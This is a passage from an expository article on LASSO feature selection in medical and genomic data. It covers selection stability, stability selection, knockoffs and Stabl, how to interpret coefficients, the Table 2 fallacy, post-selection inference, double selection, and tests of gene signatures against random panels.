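High-dimensional data often give similar scores. In *Optimizing Prognostic Biomarker Discovery in Pancreatic Cancer Through Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection* (2025), the selection methods typically had a stability below 0.4. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) predicted opioid use disorder and compared the top 100 codes between bootstrap samples using the Jaccard index, which is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The elastic net averaged 0.69,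 or about 82 shared codes out of 100, while two other methods scored 0.95 and 0.98. The Jaccard index does not correct for chance, so these values are not comparable with those from Nogueira and colleagues' measure.

### 457 models for nine outcomes

Refitting on the same patients shows how sensitive a selection is to sampling, but not whether another hospital, or a researcher who defined the disease differently, would select the same features. Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022) tested this in *Why predicting risk can’t identify ‘risk factors’*, using seven databases of insurance claims and health records from the United States, Germany and Japan. They predicted nine outcomes within a year, including heart attack, two kinds of stroke, appendicitis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

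For each outcome, they used three or four definitions based on diagnosis codes. They defined the general population in three ways, starting from a random healthcare visit in 2017, a flu vaccination, or 1 January. The candidate features were age, sex and every diagnosis and drug recorded in the previous year. Of the 588 possible combinations, 457 produced LASSO models, about 50 per outcome.

| Comparison | Result |
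|---|---|
| Features per model | 2 to 1,436 |
| Stability of the whole selected sets | at most 0.18 for any outcome |
| Stability of the 10 or 25 features with the largest coefficients | at most 0.44 |
| Features with the same sign in every model that selected them | 27% to 54%, depending on the outcome |
| AUC in other databases | slightly lower and more variable, but comparable |

The choice of database had the largest effect on which features were selected. For heart attack and non-haemorrhagic stroke, models from the same database had similar top-ten lists even when the definitions changed. Models from different databases shared few of their top features for any outcome. For the rarest diseases, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, the lists hardly overlapped even within one database. Across the nine outcomes, stability rose with the average number of patients who had the outcome (correlation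 0.89).

The stability of 0.18 is low partly because the lists differ in length. If one model selects 100 of 30,000 candidates and another selects the same 100 plus 900 more, their stability is only 0.17, even though the second list contains all of the first. The figure of 0.44 is more informative because it is based on lists of the same length, except for models that had fewer than ten features.

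Among features that appeared in at least three models, the share with a consistent sign was lowest for non-haemorrhagic stroke and highest for disseminated intravascular coagulation, a clotting disorder. The high share is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because models for rare outcomes had fewer features in common, so their features had fewer chances to change sign. Even if signs were random, a quarter of the features selected in exactly three models would have the same sign in all three, and this share would fall quickly as the number of models rose. Signs also changed among the 100 most frequently selected features for each outcome.

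Markus and colleagues did not refit models on the same data, so they can't separate chance from real differences between databases. For example, a Medicare database consists mostly of people over 65, and the features that predict stroke in them may well differ from those that predict it in younger people. Either way, the result is a warning to readers who want a list of risk factors, since most papers report one list from one database.

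The researchers recommend checking a model in several settings, or looking for risk factors with univariate analysis, which tests one feature at a time. Univariate analysis avoids the competition between correlated features, but it would rank the inflammation marker from the second section above both of the true causes it reflects, even though the marker has no effect of its own.

### Stability selection

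Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned selection frequencies into a method for choosing features. It works as follows:

1. Draw half of the patients at random, without replacement.
2. Run the LASSO over a range of λ values and record which features it selects at each λ.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, and calculate each feature's selection frequency at each λ.
4. Keep the features whose highest frequency reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

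Under two assumptions, the method limits the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) p]

Here p is the number of candidates, π is the threshold, and q is the average number of features a run selects at any value of λ in the range. The analyst can set q directly by stopping each run after a fixed number of features, such as 20, have entered. With 1,000 candidates, 20 features per run and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is 400 / (0.6 × 1,000), or 0.67.

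| Features per run | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The proof compares two halves of the data that have no patients in common. If a run selects 20 of 1,000 features and treats all noise features alike, each noise feature has at most a 2% chance of selection in one half. The chance that both halves select it is at most 0.02², or 0.0004. A feature with a frequency of 0.8 is left out of a fifth of the half-samples, which affects at most 40% of the splits, so both halves must select it in at least 60%. Because a noise feature is selected by both halves in at most 0.0004 of splits on average, the chance that its share reaches 0.6 is at most 0.0004/0.6, or 0.00067. Across 1,000 features, the expected number of noise features with a frequency of at least 0.8 is therefore at most 0.67.

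This limit applies to the number of false features, not their share of the list, so an average of 0.67 is acceptable in a list of 20 but not in a list of two.

One assumption, which is easy to accept, is that the LASSO selects true features at least as readily as random guessing would. The other, exchangeability, is that noise features are interchangeable, so the LASSO is equally likely to select any of them. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions "unachievable in practice", but found the bound quite reliable in experiments with the LASSO. The paper predicts less reliable control with group penalties, because large groups of noise features tend to be selected more often than small ones.

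Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They left six genes unchanged and turned the rest into noise by shuffling their values across the samples. A LASSO tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unchanged genes above every shuffled one. But shuffling also removed any correlation between the shuffled genes and the unchanged ones, so the test did not include a feature like the inflammation marker.

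That marker shows how the bound can fail. It has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two true causes. With many patients, the LASSO selects it in nearly every half-sample, so no threshold on selection frequency removes it.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the exchangeability assumption by instead bounding the number of selected features that have a low probability of selection in a single run, whether or not they are noise. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) defends this approach on the grounds that a feature strongly correlated with the true ones is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for prediction, but such a feature is still the wrong one for a biologist looking for a drug target.

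Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is the randomised LASSO, which gives each feature a random penalty in every run. Suppose each penalty is either λ or 2λ, with equal probability. When the marker has the heavier penalty and at least one of the true causes has the lighter one, the LASSO can leave the marker out. This combination occurs in three-eighths of the runs, so the marker's selection frequency falls to 62.5%, while both true causes can still reach 100%. A threshold of 80% then selects both causes and excludes the marker.

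If the correlations are 0.7 instead of 0.6, the same penalties leave the marker at 87.5%, but penalties of λ and 3λ bring it back to 62.5%. Varying the penalties more removes more proxies of this kind, but can also make the calculation less reliable when features are highly correlated. In the test on bacterial genes, the randomised version ranked all six real genes above the noise.

### Knockoffs

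Another way to recognise noise is to add some to the data. The knockoff method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no further information about the outcome. Yang, Menkhorst and colleagues (2025), in *PLSKO*, describe the copies as negative controls. The LASSO runs on the real and artificial features together, and each real feature gets a score:

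W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

A noise feature and its knockoff are equally likely to appear more important, so the feature's score has the same chance of being positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones belong to noise features. If 40 features score above 0.3 and two score below −0.3, about two of the 40, or 5%, are probably noise. The analyst chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps this estimated percentage below a target.

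Knockoffs can guard against selecting the inflammation marker by mistake. Unlike stability selection, this method compares the marker with a knockoff that has the same correlation of 0.6 with each true cause, so the LASSO is as likely to favor the knockoff as the real marker.

A stricter version of the rule adds one to the number of negative scores. With a target of 5%, it must select at least 20 features if it selects any, because even with no negative scores the estimate is one divided by the number selected. Analysts who want a list of five or ten biomarkers would have to accept a higher target.

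Making the copies is the harder problem. Yang and colleagues explain that common methods assume the features follow a normal distribution, which may not describe biological data well. If the knockoffs don't reproduce the correlations accurately, the share of false features can exceed the target. If the knockoffs are nearly identical to the originals, the method can't detect true features. Each run also creates different knockoffs and may select different features, so Yang and colleagues combine several runs.

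### Stabl

Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, combined artificial features with stability selection. In stability selection, the analyst has to choose the threshold in advance. Stabl sets it from the data:

1. Create one artificial feature for each real one, either as a knockoff or by shuffling the real feature's values among the patients.
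2. Draw half of the patients at random and run the LASSO, or a related method, on the real and artificial features together over a range of λ.
3. Repeat this many times, and find each feature's highest selection frequency over that range.
4. For every possible threshold, count the artificial features that reach it, add one, and divide by the number of real features that reach it.
5. Choose the threshold with the lowest ratio, and keep the real features that reach it.
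6. Fit a final model to those features without a penalty.

The ratio estimates the share of false features on the list. In the fictitious example below, Stabl would choose a threshold of 0.7 and keep 12 features.

| Threshold | Real features | Artificial features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 15 | 16/40 = 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

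Adding one keeps the shortest list from always having the lowest ratio. But Stabl selects the list with the lowest ratio, however high that ratio is. In a dataset with little signal, the lowest ratio might be 0.5, and Stabl would still return a list. Readers therefore need the ratio as well as the features.

Hédou and colleagues first tested Stabl on simulated data, where they knew the true features. Many of the simulations had 1,000 features, 25 of them informative, and between 50 and 1,000 patients. Stabl selected fewer features than the LASSO, and a smaller share of its selections were false. The two methods had similar prediction errors. The ratio at the chosen threshold consistently overestimated the share of false features, so it was a conservative estimate.

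The advantage was smaller when correlations were strong. At correlations of about 0.7, Stabl with the elastic net still selected fewer false features than the elastic net alone, but its list did not overlap any better with the true list. With 150 and 200 patients, the adaptive LASSO's list overlapped better with the true list without Stabl than with it.

They then applied Stabl to five clinical datasets:

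| Outcome | Data | Result with Stabl |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy | 37,184 RNA measurements | Nine features, less than a twentieth as many as the LASSO or elastic net |
| Severity of covid-19 | 1,463 proteins | About half as many features as the LASSO, less than a twentieth as many as the elastic net |
| Time until labour | 6,348 proteins, metabolites and immune-cell measurements | 27 features, fewer than the LASSO or elastic net |
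| Preterm birth | Vaginal bacteria in 1,569 samples | Fewer features than the LASSO or elastic net |
| Infection after surgery | Proteins and immune cells from 93 patients | 25 features, fewer than the LASSO or elastic net, with an AUC of 0.82 |

Stabl predicted about as well as the LASSO and elastic net on all five datasets. Its shorter lists are more practical because a laboratory can follow up nine RNA molecules much more easily than 200. But nobody knows the true features in these datasets, so Hédou and colleagues measured only the number of features and predictive accuracy. The evidence that Stabl's features are more reliable comes from the simulations and from their argument that many of the selected molecules make biological sense.

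Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that stability selection gave very similar results with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. On the covid-19 data, Hédou and colleagues got an AUC of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.5 no features remained and the AUC was 0.49. In their simulations, 0.3 worked best with fewer than 75 patients and 0.8 with more than 500. The findings are compatible, because 0.3 is outside the range that Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommended. Their error bound doesn't apply below 0.5, so researchers with few patients may have to choose between selecting no features and selecting features without that bound. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) also estimates the threshold from the data, but its error bound still requires exchangeability.

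Stabl's theoretical guarantee likewise assumes that the artificial features behave like the real noise features. Shuffling makes this doubtful for proxies, because a shuffled copy of the inflammation marker is uncorrelated with the two true causes. The LASSO therefore rarely selects the copy, while the real marker easily passes the threshold. Hédou and colleagues used shuffling only for the pre-eclampsia data, where fewer than 1% of features had correlations above 0.5, and knockoffs for the rest. They also warn that Stabl can leave out informative features when a few of them are enough for prediction.

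### When swapping features is harmless

Some researchers object that these scores exaggerate the problem. If the LASSO selects one of two nearly identical blood tests in half of the refits and the other in the rest, the lists differ but carry nearly the same information. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, proposed a version of Nogueira and colleagues' measure that accounts for correlations between features.

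Hamer and Dupont, in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, give an example with two pairs of strongly correlated features. Four refits each select one feature from each pair, and together they cover all four possible combinations. If there are many other candidate features, Nogueira and colleagues' stability measure gives about 1/3, which counts as poor. Hamer and Dupont argue that the selection is perfectly stable, and Sechidis and colleagues' measure gives 1 if the features within each pair are perfectly correlated.

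But Hamer and Dupont show that this measure can fall without limit when one refit selects a single feature and another selects a large group of its near-copies. Their alternative also includes how much each feature contributes to the predictions. It matches features across two refits and counts the contribution that correlated features share. If one blood test contributes as much in the first refit as its five near-copies do together in the second, they count as equivalent.

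Real data contain such pairs. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) refitted a LASSO model of breast cancer survival that had originally selected four genes, one of them listed as IGFBP5.1. Some refits instead selected IGFBP5, which has a correlation of 0.978 with IGFBP5.1 and, judging by the name, measures the same gene. Other possible substitutes were much less similar. QSCN6L1 and CDCA7 have a correlation of 0.625, so each explains only about 39% of the variation in the other, and exchanging them changes what the model measures.

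In the kidney tumour study, Liang and colleagues attribute the moderate selection frequencies to related features replacing one another, and advise against treating any of them as a biomarker on its own. But they had removed one of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.95 before running the LASSO, and then kept only one feature from each cluster of similar ones. Near-duplicates therefore can't explain why even the most stable feature was selected in only 56% of refits.

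Whether a swap is harmless also depends on which of the five promises in the first section the model is supposed to keep.

Swapping features between refits doesn't make the prediction harder to work out by hand, because a doctor can add up one short list as easily as another. However, a patient's predicted risk may still change from one refit to the next.

When the goal is to need few measurements, swapping one feature for a correlated one can even help, since a hospital can choose the cheaper of two equivalent tests. This works only where the correlation holds. In one health system, a prescription may be a good substitute for a diagnosis because doctors nearly always prescribe that drug for it, but doctors in another may use a different drug. Markus and colleagues' AUCs held up fairly well in other databases, which suggests that such failures were usually limited, but they tested whole models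 there and did not swap individual features.

When the goal is to identify the predictive features, swapping is harmful unless the researchers report groups of features. If two identical tests are each selected in 50% of refits, stability selection with a threshold of 80% rejects both, even though every refit selected one of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often a run selects at least one member of a related group. That frequency would be 100% here, so the researchers could conclude that one of the two tests matters, but the data can't show which.

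If the coefficients are meant to describe the disease, swapping features is harmful because each coefficient depends on which other features are in the model. Replacing one feature can change the coefficients of the rest, and even their signs. The sign changes that Markus and colleagues found are different from swaps, since the same feature stayed in the models but its apparent effect reversed.

A pathway network can replace one gene with a correlated one without changing its interpretation if both belong to the same pathways. If they belong to different pathways, the network may attribute the same prediction to a different biological process.

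### Why a stable set can still be wrong

Stability is easy to achieve without learning anything from the data. A program that always selects the first ten columns of a table gets a perfect score of 1. In *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, ridge regression kept every feature in every refit, which the study describes as maximal stability. Nogueira and colleagues' measure is undefined in that case, because a method that keeps everything makes no selection. *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* argues that researchers should therefore optimise stability only together with predictive accuracy.

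The inflammation marker predicts well even though it is a proxy, and the LASSO selects it more consistently as the number of patients grows. A larger study would therefore make researchers more confident if they had mistaken the marker for what it stands in for.

Errors in the data can produce equally stable selections. If the data include the heart failure prescription from the previous section, which a doctor wrote only after the diagnosis, the LASSO will select it in nearly every refit. Refits on one hospital's records share that hospital's patients, tests and coding habits. Markus and colleagues' stroke models had similar top features within one database but different ones elsewhere, so a high selection frequency in a single database is weak evidence about other patients.

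Settling the choice between correlated features in advance can also make a method more stable. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) made the LASSO's selections more stable by ranking features by predictive power, adjusted for correlation, and penalising lower-ranked features more heavily. If the ranking consistently favours one of two correlated genes, the refits will tend to select that gene, but their agreement is not evidence that this gene, rather than the other, affects the disease.

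## What a selected feature's coefficient tells a clinician

A LASSO coefficient is the change in the model's weighted sum of features when one feature rises by one unit and the other selected features stay the same. It describes an association in the data, and the L1 penalty has usually shrunk it towards zero.

### Units, comparisons and zeros

A reader who doesn't know a coefficient's scale could mistake a moderate association for a very strong one. If the standard deviation of creatinine is 0.2 mg/dL, a logistic coefficient of 0.3 per standard deviation is the same as 1.5 per mg/dL. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 1.35, while an increase of 1 mg/dL multiplies them by 4.48.

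A selected feature's coefficient is adjusted only for the other features the LASSO kept. If the model includes creatinine and age but not diabetes, the creatinine coefficient includes part of the risk associated with diabetes, because among patients of the same age, those with higher creatinine are more likely to have diabetes.

Shrinkage makes most associations look weaker than they are. If the penalty reduces a logistic coefficient from 0.8 to 0.3, the odds ratio (the factor by which a one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the odds) falls from 2.23 to 1.35. When features are correlated, the LASSO can also make an association look stronger than it is. The inflammation marker in the second section had no effect of its own, but the LASSO gave it a coefficient of up to 0.5.

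A coefficient of zero means only that the feature, given the others in the model, improved the fit too little to outweigh the penalty. In *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2022) predicted the body fat of 251 men from age, height, weight and ten body measurements. Weight and the body measurements had an average correlation of 0.65 with one another, so a measurement that the LASSO drops may predict body fat nearly as well as one that it keeps. Kammer and colleagues warn against calling a dropped measurement "not predictive".

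### One drug dose, three coefficients

A coefficient can change sign when another feature enters the model. In the uniLasso example from the third section, suppose x₁ is the severity of an illness, with variance 1, and x₂ is the dose of a drug. Doctors give sicker patients more of the drug, so x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise of variance 1. Organ damage is x₁ − 0.3x₂.

If two patients' doses differ by one unit and the doctor knows nothing else, the patient on the higher dose is probably sicker, by half a unit on average, because severity accounts for half of the variance in dose. The expected difference in damage is then 0.5 − 0.3, or +0.2. If the doctor knows that both patients are equally sick, the expected difference is −0.3.

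The table gives the coefficients from a very large sample. The LASSO standardises both features, so its coefficients have been converted back to the original units.

| Model | Severity | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alone | | +0.2 |
| Both features, no penalty | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| LASSO, λ = 0.05 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| LASSO, λ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |

The +0.2 is the right number for predicting from prescriptions alone which patients have more damage, and the −0.3 is right for comparing equally sick patients. The −0.3 is also the effect of raising the dose, but only because nothing except severity influences both dose and damage in this example. A doctor who saw only the last row might conclude that the dose doesn't matter.

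### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list all of a model's coefficients in their second table. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, describe the mistake of reading them all as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. The model adjusts for smoking and age, which may influence both infection and stroke.

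If those are the only common causes, the HIV coefficient estimates the total effect of infection. The smoking coefficient estimates only part of smoking's effect, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. Suppose smoking directly causes two extra strokes per 100 people and also raises the share infected by ten percentage points, and infection causes five extra strokes per 100 people infected. The total effect of smoking is 2.5 extra strokes per 100 people, but a model that adjusts for HIV would give 2. The age coefficient likewise leaves out any effect age has through smoking and HIV.

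Unmeasured causes make the problem worse. Suppose that chronic stress leads people to smoke and also raises their risk of stroke. The HIV coefficient is still right, because stress affects infection only through smoking, which the model includes. But the smoking coefficient includes part of the effect of stress on stroke. The age coefficient is wrong too, even though stress and age are unrelated in the population. If smoking becomes more common with age, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to smoke because of stress, so comparing smokers of different ages also compares people under different amounts of stress.

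Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the coefficient of the main exposure, or fitting a separate model for each effect. In their example, the model for the effect of HIV would include HIV, smoking and age, the model for the effect of smoking would include smoking and age, and the model for the effect of age would include only age.

A LASSO prediction model usually has no main exposure. The penalty keeps any feature that improves the prediction, including early consequences of the disease, so there is no reason to expect any coefficient to be a total effect. Researchers still interpret the coefficients. Markus and colleagues, whose own models often differed in the signs of their coefficients, cite published studies that used LASSO or similar models to find "risk factors" for eye diseases, death from covid-19, suicide attempts and breast cancer.

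### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma pattern in the first section comes from a US project in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the researchers noticed the pattern because one of their methods produced readable rules. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, the more aggressive treatment. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

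A later abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, calls the pattern "not necessarily right or wrong". It predicted outcomes accurately under existing care, but using it to decide whom to admit would be dangerous.

The project's logistic regression also gave asthma a negative coefficient. The researchers could correct this by changing that one number to zero or a positive value. A positive value would have come from medical judgement, since the data contained little information about untreated asthma patients and withholding care to collect more would have been unethical. A sign-preserving method such as uniLasso would not have helped, because asthma was also associated with a lower risk when considered alone.

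An L1 penalty could have made the problem harder to find. If inhaler prescriptions recorded asthma more completely than diagnosis codes did, the LASSO might drop the diagnosis and give the prescription a negative coefficient. A doctor could easily read that as evidence that inhalers protect patients. Setting the asthma coefficient to zero would not change the model, because it would already be zero.

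Deleting asthma from the data and refitting has the same weakness. Suppose asthma has a standardised coefficient of −0.5 in a linear model, and a second feature has no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.8 with asthma. Without asthma, the second feature's unpenalised coefficient is −0.5 × 0.8, or −0.4, which a LASSO with λ = 0.1 shrinks to −0.3. Patients one standard deviation higher on asthma are on average 0.8 standard deviations higher on the second feature, so the model still lowers their predictions by 0.24, about half as much as before. If this effect is spread across several features, each coefficient may be too small to notice.

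### What a visible coefficient can reveal

The pneumonia project is also a strong argument for readable models. Its neural networks predicted better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 on one dataset, but the researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned. For example, it might have given pregnant women a low risk because they too received intensive treatment.

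Caruana and colleagues later fitted a different readable model to data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. In its curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. The original project had not recognised either pattern, although logistic regression was one of its methods, so being able to inspect a coefficient is evidently not enough if nobody questions it.

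The curves also revealed a problem in the heart rate data. The database used zero for rates that were normal or unmeasured, so 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. A LASSO would normally fit one straight line through the zeros and the abnormal rates, and a clinician could not detect the problem from its single coefficient.

A doctor who checks the coefficients' signs will notice only the errors that look surprising. The doctor would accept the inflammation marker's positive coefficient because anyone would expect it, but the correct −0.3 for drug dose might look like a mistake to someone who has seen patients on high doses do badly. An unexpected sign is therefore a reason to investigate how the data arose, which doctors can do far more easily with a list of coefficients than with a neural network.

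### Why ordinary p-values fail after selection

Many researchers run the LASSO, refit the selected features by ordinary regression and report the p-values. These p-values are too small, because the LASSO chose those features for their strong associations in the same sample.

Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated noise features, and least squares estimates each coefficient with a standard error of 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the LASSO keeps the features whose estimates are more than two standard errors from zero, about five of the 100. Refitting the model with only these features gives each a p-value below 0.05. Only 5% of noise features should be significant at this threshold, but all the noise features in the final table are.

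Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) point out in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* that a feature has a different true coefficient in every model that contains it. With ten candidate features there are 5,120 such coefficients, and the data determine which ones the researcher estimates. A confidence interval is therefore meaningful only if the researcher says which coefficient it is for.

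### Intervals for the selected features

The simplest remedy is sample splitting. The analyst runs the LASSO on half the patients, then fits an ordinary regression with the selected features to the other half. Because the second half wasn't used to select features, the regression's p-values and confidence intervals are valid for the coefficients of the selected model. However, each step uses only half the data, and another random split may select different features.

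Selective inference uses all the patients both to select features and to estimate their coefficients, and it corrects for the selection. Lee and colleagues, who developed the method, proved that the LASSO selects a given set of features, with given signs, exactly when the outcomes satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Among datasets that satisfy these inequalities, each estimate follows a normal distribution truncated to the allowed values, and the method uses this distribution to calculate p-values and intervals.

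In the example with 100 noise features, an estimate of 0.25 is 2.5 standard errors from zero and has an ordinary p-value of 0.012. But only 4.6% of noise features pass the cutoff of two standard errors, so about 27% of those selected (0.012/0.046) have an estimate at least this large. An estimate four standard errors from zero is still convincing, with a p-value of about 0.001 when corrected in the same way.

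The calculation assumes that the analyst fixed λ in advance. Cross-validation uses the outcomes to choose λ, and the method does not account for this extra selection step. The intervals can also be extremely wide when a feature barely passes the cutoff. *Is Seeing Believing?* did not report the average interval length in its cancer genomics simulations because many intervals had an infinite upper or lower bound.

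The debiased LASSO estimates something else, namely the coefficients in the full model with all the candidate features. *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (2013) gives the correction:

debiased β = LASSO β + (1/n) M Xᵀ(y − Xβ)

Here X contains the features, y − Xβ is the residual from the LASSO fit, and M is an approximate inverse of the features' covariance matrix. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, M has no effect and the correction undoes the soft thresholding. In the three-feature example from the second section, the coefficient of 0.3 returns to 0.8, and the dropped feature's coefficient returns from zero to −0.3. Every candidate feature therefore has an estimate and an interval, but the result is no longer a short model. The intervals also rely on the linear model being correct and on few features having true effects.

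Two simulation studies compared these methods using 90% intervals. One, by Kammer and colleagues, mainly studied linear regression. With 17 realistic features and λ chosen by cross-validation, selective inference typically had coverage within one percentage point of the target, but 26% of runs produced unstable intervals. They still recommend selective inference in most cases, together with selection frequencies. In the body fat data, the LASSO selected 11 features, but only four (abdomen, wrist, age and height) had intervals that excluded zero. The LASSO selected each of those four in at least 95% of refits, and each of the other seven in at most 57%.

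Schemet and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models*, found that selective inference performed worse in survival models. When cross-validation chose λ, its intervals contained the true coefficient much less than 90% of the time. Sample splitting and the debiased LASSO came close to 90% in many settings with at least 300 patients, each judged against the coefficient it is meant to estimate. The debiased LASSO had the shortest intervals in the simulations, but in data from a breast cancer cohort its intervals for yes-or-no features were much wider than those from selective inference. For a survival model tuned in the usual way, by cross-validation, sample splitting is therefore safer for reporting on the selected model, provided there are enough patients to split.

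### Estimating the effect of one treatment

None of these intervals makes an association causal. To estimate a treatment's effect, a researcher has to adjust for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. A LASSO fitted only to predict the outcome can leave out such a confounder.

Suppose a treatment has no effect, severity raises the outcome by 0.1 per standard deviation, and treatment and severity have a correlation of 0.8. The sample has 1,000 patients, and the outcome's noise has a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.15, the LASSO usually drops severity. The treatment then gets a coefficient of about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, with a standard error of 0.032, so it looks statistically significant.

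Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, proposed double selection to prevent this:

1. Use the LASSO to select the features that predict the treatment.
2. Use it again to select the features that predict the outcome, leaving out the treatment.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every feature selected in either step, without a penalty.

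In the example, the first step keeps severity because it strongly predicts treatment. The treatment's coefficient in the final regression is then zero on average, and its standard error rises to 0.053. Only this coefficient can be interpreted causally, and only if the dataset contains all the important confounders. Interpreting the other coefficients as causal effects would still be the Table 2 fallacy.

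The earlier example of the drug dose shows how the targets differ. With λ = 0.2, the LASSO selected severity and dropped the dose.

| Method | Target for severity | Target for dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting or selective inference | 0.7, because the selected model omits the dose | none |
| Debiased LASSO | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Double selection, with dose as the treatment | none | −0.3 |

Health researchers have begun to use double selection. *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning* (2024) applied it to surgery for appendicitis in patients with several long-term conditions, because the LASSO's shrinkage might otherwise exclude variables that matter for clinical decisions. *Women's empowerment and intimate partner violence among pregnant women in Northern Ghana* (2026) repeated the procedure for each of 15 exposure-outcome pairs, so each effect had its own controls.

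Double selection fails when both steps miss the same confounder. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, found that this could cause large biases even with 10,000 observations, 4,000 candidate controls and only five that mattered. The debiased LASSO had the same problem. The LASSO is most likely to miss controls that vary little, such as rare diagnoses. Choosing a smaller λ did not reliably help. Wüthrich and Zhu advise checking whether the estimate changes when λ is larger than the theory recommends, and adding controls that earlier research has shown to matter. When there are fewer controls than patients, they suggest ordinary regression on all the controls, using standard errors designed for many controls. In their simulations, this removed the bias but made the confidence intervals somewhat wider.

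If doctors can name the likely confounders in advance, selecting among them may be unnecessary. *A comparison of full model specification and backward elimination of potential confounders* (2022) simulated 3,960 scenarios with a prespecified list of confounders. Dropping some confounders with backward elimination, an older stepwise method, made the estimated effect more accurate in fewer than 3% of the scenarios, and by at most 3%.

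## Testing whether a selected gene list beats a random one

The p-values and intervals in the previous section apply to one feature at a time, but studies of gene activity often make a claim about a whole list, for example that ten genes diagnose a disease. A high AUC supports that claim only if the model predicts better than chance and its genes predict better than other genes would. Researchers can test the first condition by shuffling the outcomes and the second by drawing random gene lists.

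### Shuffled outcomes and random panels

Label shuffling tests whether the model has learned anything about the outcome:

1. Build the model and measure its AUC on the test patients.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the training patients, so that only chance links them to the genes.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the gene selection, and measure the new model's AUC on the same test patients with their true outcomes.
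4. Do this about 1,000 times, and count how often a shuffled model matches or beats the original AUC.

If the model performs at least as well on r of B shuffles of the outcomes as it does on the true outcomes, the p-value is (1 + r) / (1 + B). With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Gene selection has to be repeated for each shuffle, as it is for each fold in cross-validation, because the original genes were chosen using the true outcomes.

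The random-panel test keeps the real outcomes but replaces the selected genes with random ones. The analyst draws a random panel of the same length as the selected list, fits a model to it on the training patients with the same penalty, and measures its AUC on the test patients. After perhaps 2,000 panels, the same formula gives a p-value. Because the random panels are fitted to real outcomes, they can predict very well, so a model can easily pass the shuffling test and fail this one.

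The result depends on which genes the analyst draws the random panels from. Drawing from every gene measured tests the whole selection procedure. If the analyst first narrowed 10,000 genes to 300 candidates and then ran the LASSO, drawing from the 300 tests only what the LASSO added. Random wiring can serve as a similar control for a pathway network.

### Signatures of breast cancer

In the early 2000s, several groups published "signatures", lists of genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicted the course of the disease, but the lists had very few genes in common. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalysed the seven largest studies that had predicted the outcome of any cancer from gene activity. Michiels and colleagues drew many random training groups, whereas the standard approach was to select genes in one training group and test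 them in one validation group. The selected genes depended strongly on which patients were in the training group, and in five of the seven studies the models classified patients no better than chance.

Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues reported in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005) that a single well-known dataset could have produced many equally predictive gene lists. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to share half their genes.

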